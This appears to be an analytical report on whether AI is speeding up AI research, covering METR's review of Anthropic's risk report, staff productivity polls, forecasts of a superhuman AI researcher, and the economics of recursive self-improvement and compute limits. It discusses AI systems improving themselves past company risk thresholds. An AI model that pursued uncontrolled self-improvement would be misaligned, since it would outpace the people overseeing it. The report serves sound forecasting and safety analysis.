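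Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

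Publishing the missing evidence would let more people debate the question but might not settle it. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters. METR takes no payment from AI companies and lives on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

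Anthropic's behaviour in August suggests that it was understating how much AI sped up research, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress. In its public risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa found that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

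METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why faster staff don't make an equally faster company

METR's assessment cites informal polls in which Anthropic employees said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, using Claude Mythos 5, they had given about half that. Employees voted by clicking emojis on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR trusts the 12-fold figure less than any other number in its assessment.

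Even if the employees were exactly right, the company's overall progress would speed up by less than 12 times. Suppose people on a ten-week research project spend four weeks writing code and studying results, and six weeks waiting for computers to finish training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes about a third of a week. The computers still need six weeks, so the project takes about 6.3 weeks and the overall speed-up is about 1.6 times. If the people worked infinitely fast, it would still be only about 1.7 times.

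In general, if people's work makes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s).

A 12-fold gain in staff speed would double the overall pace if f were about 55%. That value isn't absurd, so the employees' figure of 12 and METR's figure of 2 could both be right.

Real research is more flexible than this. While one training run is going, researchers can prepare the next, or use the time they've saved to design a better experiment. This helps only up to a point, because all the experiments have to share the same computers, and many of the extra ones test ideas that weren't promising enough to try before.

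The employees may also be counting work they wouldn't otherwise have done. An engineer might use AI to build a chart of her test results in an hour. Making the chart by hand would have taken 12 hours, so she wouldn't have made it. She can truthfully report that she did the job 12 times as fast, though the chart may be worth only an hour of her time to the company.

METR had already criticised this kind of evidence when it supported the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's February risk report cited a staff survey as part of its case that the risk from automated research was very low. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

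### What happened when METR ran an experiment

METR distrusts self-reports partly because of a controlled trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

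The trial doesn't justify dismissing reports of large gains at AI companies, though it is often used that way. The programmers believed they were 1.25 times as fast but were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees overestimated theirs by the same factor, they would be eight times as productive instead of 12. The error could be much larger with better tools and an emoji poll. The trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but we can't use it to work out how much to correct their estimates now.

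The tools have also changed a great deal. In newer data that METR described in February 2026, programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect.

METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because programmers' choices had begun to skew the results. The trial randomly forbade AI on some tasks, and many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, which were presumably the ones where AI helped most.

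No comparable trial exists for researchers at a leading AI company. Such a trial would have to stop some of them from using AI for months, then somehow measure how much each group contributed to a better model.

### What the companies measure themselves

The simplest measure of a speedup is how much code engineers produce. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because Claude writes much of the code and lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

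In September Anthropic published a more ambitious measure. It sorted its AI research work by how much of it Claude does, and estimated that the share Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models for the ratings, so they may overstate Claude's role.

If people spent no time at all on the work that AI leads, that would free 26% of everybody's time and let the same staff do about 1.35 times as much. That is well short of 12 times, so if the gain that employees report is real, most of it must come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

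OpenAI instead measures how often agents finish real research tasks. In October, they finished 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. These figures don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving because of the agents' work. In September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. It aims to have a system that can do research with much less help by March 2028.

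OpenAI's published success rates aren't enough to show whether agents save time, because that also depends on how long people take to check the agents' work. As a rough example, a team might have 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours, or 600 hours in all. If agents attempt every task and finish 35, people still have to check all 100 attempts and do the other 65 tasks themselves. This takes 440 hours if each check takes half an hour, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If each check takes three hours, the total is 690 hours, which is longer than the team would have taken without agents.

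The company measures therefore neither confirm nor contradict METR's doubling, but they do show that companies are handing rapidly growing amounts of work to AI.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used its numbers to bring forward their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

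They first needed the AI-attributable acceleration, which leaves out the part of the speed-up that comes from hiring and other causes. One natural way to calculate it is

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + (AI's share × (total acceleration − 1)).

With a total of 1.9 and a share of 80%, this comes to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If we start from METR's rounder figure of 2 and assume the causes multiply rather than add, we get 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7.

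That single number depends on two uncertain ones. The table applies the same formula to other values for both.

| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (other companies' models included) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's main benchmark estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

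Lifland and colleagues stress that 1.7 means more than it sounds, because it refers to overall progress, not employee productivity. Under the formula for the research project, if people's work takes up 55% of the time, they have to become about four times as fast to speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.7. If their work takes up only 40%, as in the ten-week project, no increase in their speed is enough.

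#### Why the August model missed it

The August model put the chance of an acceleration this large at less than 4% using Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Reaching 1.7 in November is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The authors have several possible explanations but aren't sure of any. One is how the model treats coding when AI can do almost all of it. More generally, they infer that each point AI models gain on Epoch's index has recently added more to their usefulness to researchers than it used to. If a programmer's AI assistant goes from needing correction every ten minutes to every two hours, the programmer's output may rise far more than the assistant's test score.

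Alternatively, the August model may have been roughly right and METR's estimate too high. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would be ten times as likely to report a figure like this if the true acceleration were at least 1.7 as if it were lower. Somebody who fully trusted the 4% in August should then raise it to only about 29%. The authors raised it much further, so they must have decided that the model hadn't deserved much trust. That is reasonable given how often forecasters underestimated AI over the previous two years, but it is a judgement about the model and doesn't follow from METR's data.

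#### Six routes to a date

The group then estimated when a SAR would arrive in six ways.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports | The productivity gain that employees report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks at each level keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
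| Usefulness per index point | Each further point on Epoch's index adds more to research speed than the last, and this effect keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, filtered | Only the simulated futures that reach 1.7 in November 2026 are relevant | February 2027 (median) |

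The research taste method gives two dates because allowing for uncertainty in its settings changes the result. The usefulness per index point method also gives two, depending on how much AI was contributing a year ago. If it was contributing almost nothing, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date is July. If the employees' reports are accurate, some of the speed-up had already happened by then, and the date is December.

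Davidson, who studies the economics of very rapid AI progress, gives an estimate for superintelligence rather than for a SAR, which should come first. In his toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI improvement can sustain itself without more hardware.

In the last and most complicated method, the group ran the August model many times with different settings, kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and looked at when a SAR arrived in those. Unlike most of the simpler methods, this one allows for AI speeding up research further as it improves. Also requiring that the AI-attributable acceleration was only 1.2 in May makes the dates later, because the runs that meet both conditions have slower growth than the typical run that meets only the first.

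Five of the six methods give 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share so much of their data. Most depend on what happened at one company in about a year. If METR has misinterpreted what happened, several of the dates would shift together.

Their inputs also have weaknesses. METR considers staff reports of this kind very weak evidence, and the authors acknowledge that they may be too optimistic. Anthropic's automation figures fit more than one curve. A straight line from less than 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, taking the first as 1%, passes 90% in February 2027. A SAR also has to match the best human researchers, so Claude might not qualify even if it led 100% of tasks under supervision.

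In the filtered model's typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Some of the runs that the filter keeps may therefore have the right acceleration for the wrong reason.

On the other hand, most of the simple methods ignore the possibility that AI will speed up research more as it improves. If it does, and the methods are otherwise correct, their dates are too late.

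#### What the critics accept

Mowshowitz accepts METR's doubling and its view that AI causes most of it, but he complains that people shouldn't have been surprised. In September, Anthropic had already reported an acceleration by a factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that accompanies the model's release. He shifted his own views only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, and he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could still appear.

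Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up on benchmarks, but thinks much of this was catching up with its competitors. He also doubts that gains on an index are good evidence of gains in real research, where OpenAI's data show far shorter task lengths. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

Both men could be right about 2026 and still disagree about 2027. A SAR needs good judgement about which experiments are worth running, but almost all the measured acceleration is on tasks where someone else has already made that choice. Lifland and colleagues expect this judgement, or research taste, to keep improving along with AI's other abilities. If it lags, Anthropic could still be unwilling to dismiss any of its best researchers, even if AI made its researchers several times as productive.

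## Would AI that does AI research keep improving itself faster?

AI would keep improving faster if each improvement raised its research ability by more than it raised the difficulty of finding the next one. Current estimates put AI research fairly near that threshold, some above it and some below. A shortage of chips could slow the process either way.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that is far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

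AI could improve itself as a single program that rewrites its own code, which is what many people picture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement could equally come from a research organisation made up of AI agents, human staff, automatic tests and a lot of computers, as long as each round of improvement makes the organisation better at the next.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, though. An AI that is twice as good at research will still make slower progress if the next discovery is three times as hard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and work out when an acceleration would sustain itself.

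### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe research with an *idea production function*, which relates the rate of discovery to the effort that goes into it. A simple version for AI software is

improvement in A per year = c × R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the efficiency of the software, so it doubles if better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. R is research effort, and c is a constant.

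The exponent λ (lambda) allows for diminishing returns to parallel work. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make discoveries only about 32 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β.

While people do the research, steady growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, where r = λ/β, so if r is 2, efficiency quadruples. Ho and Whitfill (2025) call r the returns to R&D in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

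Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and growth gets faster as the software improves, even without more chips or people. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same.

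A hypothetical company illustrates both cases over four doublings of software efficiency. It starts with 1,000 AI researchers, who never duplicate one another's work, and their first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Time, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Time, if it takes 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
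| Second | 2,000 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Third | 4,000 | 6.8 months | 18.8 months |
| Fourth | 8,000 | 5.1 months | 23.4 months |
| Total | | 33 months | 69 months |

In the faster case, r is about 1.7. The second doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes nine months. In the slower case, r is about 0.76, and the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

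Duplication can turn the first case into the second. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers get only 41% more done. The second doubling then takes 12.7 months instead of nine, and each later one takes longer still. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

#### Faster and faster, but not infinite

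If AI's abilities take a year to double, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which AI's abilities become infinite by a definite date.

Toby Ord thinks such models make this kind of growth look too easy. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that such growth requires the time for one trip around the loop to fall rapidly towards zero. Each trip includes training a new model and putting it to work, which is hard to do in a few hours.

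But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Suppose each trip around the loop takes a month, the shortest time possible, and four successive trips improve the software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After four months the software is 1,024 times as efficient. The world could change dramatically without infinite growth, so Ord's result doesn't rule out such a change.

#### A fading loop can still go a long way

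Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring a burst of rapid progress. Suppose automation gives the company in the slower case ten times as many researchers overnight. The first doubling in efficiency then takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, but the software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 40 months.

Whether r is above 1 determines how long the acceleration lasts. Even if r is below 1, a large and sudden increase in research effort from automation could make progress extremely fast for several years before the loop fades.

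### What past research tells us about r

Ideas have been getting harder to find in most fields that economists have studied. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s.

For chips, r was high, at about 5, because research effort doubled about four times over that period while chip density doubled about 21 times. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that people can do enough additional work in the time available.

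AI software has a much shorter record. Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that its efficiency roughly triples each year. Staff numbers at leading companies and the world's supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so research effort probably has too. This puts r at the threshold of 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, gives higher figures. According to Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, it cites central estimates for r of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed it in a personal capacity.

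These estimates are shaky because researchers have to infer the effort that went into each advance. Companies publish how many people they employ, but that number includes salespeople and others who don't work on algorithms. Outsiders also know little about how much computation has gone into leading models since 2024, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger training runs.

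In March 2025 Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gave a roughly even chance that a software-only loop would accelerate. That seems reasonable given how close the estimates are to 1.

### How large and how fast?

Forethought later tried to estimate the size of the explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. The model depends on four quantities: how much automation initially speeds up research, the value of r, how much duplication there is, and how far software can improve before it reaches its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden run the model many times, using a wide range of values for each quantity, and look at how often different outcomes occur.

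They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These figures assume the recent pace of progress, which came from both better software and more chips, while progress in the explosion would have to come from software alone.

The 60% is compatible with an even chance that r is above 1, since the initial burst could deliver three years' progress even if the loop then faded. Ten years' progress in one year would still fall far short of the boundless growth people associate with "explosion".

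In the Hinton paper's best-known calculation, AI progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if AI automates all the research and r stays in the same range. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

The simple formula shows roughly how much that depends on r. If software efficiency initially triples each year and researchers never duplicate work, progress becomes ten times as fast after 1.7 years with an r of 1.9, and after nearly five years with an r of 1.2. So a year and a half is at the fast end of what these assumptions allow, unless progress starts faster or automation suddenly increases research effort.

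A jump is plausible. The paper estimates that one leading company could run AI equivalent to millions of top human researchers on its existing computers, compared with the few thousand people now working on its models. But the estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's leading models.

All of these figures start from full automation, but an earlier model of Davidson's covers the period before it. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives his median estimate as 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% range from under a year to more than 12 years.

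### Software, chip design and chip production

The loop described so far involves only software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two others that involve chips.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, methods for adapting models after training, and how models use computing power while they run. A company can try these improvements on the chips it already owns, so this is the quickest of the three loops.

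In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. The history of chips suggests high returns to this work, but a factory has to make each new design before anyone can use it. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. This loop is even slower because it includes building the factories.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the loops can add up, so a software loop that would fade by itself might keep going when combined with the others. Suppose software contributes 0.7 of the strength needed for acceleration, and better AI also earns money for more chips and data, which contributes another 0.4. The total of 1.1 is enough, although neither loop could sustain acceleration alone.

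AI companies already use this financial loop when they sell access to a model and spend the money on computers. It doesn't require robots or a measurable effect on the wider economy. But progress can only accelerate as fast as companies can buy and install chips, so the loop is unlikely to produce a year's progress in five weeks.

### Would a million researchers run out of chips?

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea will work until they try it. They train one model with the change and another without it, and compare the results. Each experiment uses chips, so if the number of chips stayed the same, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

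Experiments use an enormous amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the other 90% into experiments. AI researchers also need chips to run on, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

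#### The weak-link formula

The formula for the ten-week research project extends to any number of steps that have to happen one after another:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + … + sₙ/xₙ),

where each s is the share of the original time that a step took and each x is how many times faster it has become.

Suppose an AI research project has ten steps that each take the same amount of time. Nine consist of thinking or programming, and AI makes them instant. The tenth is a training run that takes as long as before, so the whole project goes ten times faster. A far cleverer AI would not speed it up further unless it could also shorten the training run.

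Making the nine steps ten times as fast speeds up the whole process 5.3 times, but making them a thousand times as fast speeds it up only 9.9 times. This is a serious problem for a feedback loop, because the extra researchers each improvement provides soon add almost no speed.

The same formula applies to algorithms. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one, the total can't fall below half its original amount. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI research may go through "growth spurts", which end when AI has improved the parts it is good at.

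#### How far can thinking replace computing?

The weak-link formula assumes that research always combines effort and computing power in the same way. But researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or get more out of old results. How much this helps depends on how easily research effort can replace computing power.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), to measure how easily a company can use chips in place of researchers, or the reverse. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers, the company raises its ratio of chips to researchers by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and by about 20% when σ is 2.

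Suppose researchers and computing power matter equally at first, and computing power then stays fixed. If σ is below 1, even unlimited researchers can multiply research output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Most that unlimited researchers can achieve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the output |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A fairly small error in σ can therefore make a minor bottleneck look decisive. A value of 0.5 would leave very little room for an intelligence explosion through software alone, while 0.9 would leave plenty.

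In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. They got contradictory answers. In one version of their model, companies could easily replace computing power with researchers. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they could hardly do so at all.

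Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses and therefore weak evidence, but managers would at least know whether their teams are usually short of researchers or computing power.

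#### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms can let the same chips run more experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Training runs that now take months could also become shorter.

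This is a good reply if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality. It is much weaker if they can learn only from experiments that use nearly as much computation as the largest training run. A company with a fixed number of chips could then run no more experiments than before, however efficient its algorithms became.

Some evidence supports the less favourable case. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been much greater for large training runs than for small ones. Some of the best ideas seem to help only when a company has enough computing power to use them. If so, an AI that discovered many such ideas at once might have to wait years for the chips.

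But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long shortage of chips would look for different algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do. We can't judge from the historical record how successful they would be, because the leading companies have never faced such a shortage.

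The compute objection is a strong argument against the idea that a million AI researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, but a much weaker one against a speed-up of five or ten times, which even the weak-link example allows. Anthropic's progress may also help test how much compute limits research. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs mattered equally, AI could at most double research output with a given supply of chips. The AI Futures Project already calculates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If that figure keeps rising well above 2 without a matching rise in computing power, compute must limit research less than those assumptions imply.

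### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close today's AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points. The condition becomes

r × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1.

If r is 1, each point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

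The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If we take that figure at face value and spread it over the 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point.

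The threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. The next table applies the same formula to the paper's collected estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming that research effort triples every year. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
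| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining (the paper's choice) | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The Hinton paper's upper figure for r, 1.9, would lower the threshold to 8%. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold since companies began to use AI coders widely, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The Hinton paper concludes that the productivity gains from AI have not clearly reached the level needed for an explosion.

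Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold and would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain an acceleration. The method of Cunningham and colleagues gives a gap of that size if AI made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. That is quite possible, because they call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because it includes computing power.

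The trend may matter more than the present gap. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, though nobody would have judged the earlier step a failure. Anthropic's staff polls suggest that the productivity gain from AI doubled within months this year. Taken literally, a doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better. The polls are too unreliable to show that AI's self-improvement is accelerating, but they are a reason to watch the trend.

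Measurements of AI agents working alone are less encouraging. In the model-training contest that METR used as a test, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, according to The Decoder, and had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR's AI agents found a few improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. Cunningham, who also led this study, compares them to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches. A company can't get a self-sustaining loop by adding more of these agents, although better agents might find harder improvements.

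Forecasters considered a large acceleration unlikely even before these measurements. In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Two economists who worked on the September paper are less willing to dismiss it. In a July 2026 METR note, they list shortages of data, chips and experiments among the possible causes that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

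### Getting better at what?

An accelerating loop requires AI to get better at improving AI, but not at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad abilities that affect the economy, and think acceleration in the narrow ones is more likely in the near future.

Programming and mathematics suit a self-improvement loop because a computer can quickly check the results. An AI can try thousands of ways to speed up a program and keep the fastest, but it can't test thousands of company strategies for ten years each to find the best one. It could therefore learn to solve famous mathematical problems and design excellent training algorithms while remaining a mediocre manager.

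That would count as an intelligence explosion under the feedback-loop calculation, yet it might change most people's lives little. The narrow gains could also spread to other abilities. An AI that was only trying to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from a handful of examples while doing a job, as people do. It could then pick up many of the missing abilities at work, and the experience of its copies could make up for much of what it hadn't learned in training.

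## What could delay AGI by years or decades?

AGI could arrive much later than the November forecasts if the supply of money, power and chips stops growing so fast, if present methods lack an essential ability, or if people decide to slow development. A supply shortage by itself would probably add only a few years to a typical median forecast. Delays of decades are most plausible if the shortage comes while AI still lacks an essential ability.

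### Will money, power and chips run short?

In 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that AGI will probably either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. Companies have improved AI mainly by using far more computing power and more researchers each year, and neither can keep growing at recent rates much past 2030. If AI hasn't started to speed up its own development by then, progress will slow.

Todd expected that by about 2028 somebody would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That training run might cost $10 billion, which a large technology company can afford. The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, comparable to the Apollo programme, and the generation after that would take trillions.

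Electricity, chips and talented people also run short at about the same point. By Todd's figures, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could fairly easily make five times as many by using capacity that now serves mobile phones, but making fifty times as many would be extremely hard. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the industry can't repeat that tenfold growth many times before it runs out of talented people.

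Spending has not slowed yet. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of American output. Fortune reported that Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, nearly as much as Todd's estimate of its AI chip sales for all of 2024.

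Power and memory are tighter constraints. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. About 200 such sites would use 40% of American electricity. AI chips also need a lot of fast memory, and SK Hynix, one of the few companies that make it, said in October 2025 that it had already sold everything it could produce in 2026.

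Toby Ord expects slower growth partly because some of the recent growth can't be repeated. Companies moved money from other projects into AI, and chip factories switched from other products to AI chips. Once AI chips take up most of the factories' capacity, production can grow only as fast as companies build new factories. Human writing is limited too, since each year's new books and papers add very little to what developers already have.

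An invented example shows how much delay this could cause. At the start of 2027, a forecaster thinks that AGI will need up to a trillion times today's effective compute, and that each tenfold increase along the way is equally likely to be the one that achieves it. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year until the end of 2030. After that, computing power and algorithms each improve by only 50% a year, so effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year. The chance she gives AGI of arriving in any given year falls from about 9% to about 3%.

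| | If growth continues | If growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of AGI by | Mid-2032 | Late 2035 |
| 90% chance of AGI by | End of 2036 | 2049 |

The slowdown adds only about three years to her median date for AGI, but more than twelve to the date by which she is 90% confident it will have arrived. Todd's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a long tail, meaning a real chance that AGI comes much later, than to expect AGI by 2030. He thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, and said his estimate ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

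The money AI earns and the research it does might also carry progress past these limits, and both look more promising than they did in 2025. But a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips and delay progress by several years.

### What might present methods lack?

More computing power may be enough to reach AGI if AI already has every necessary ability in a weak form. But if present methods leave out something necessary, a company could spend trillions of dollars and still not get there.

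#### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that language models don't keep learning after training. If a manager explains how the firm handles refunds, the model can use the explanation in that conversation, but its network doesn't change. Developers can have it write notes for later, but notes are a poor substitute for what a person absorbs in six months at a job.

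An AI that joined a company without special training, and improved over six months as much as a good new employee does, would refute Karpathy's argument. The closest test in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. So AI has become much better at learning new rules within a session, but the test doesn't measure the separate skill of accumulating experience over months.

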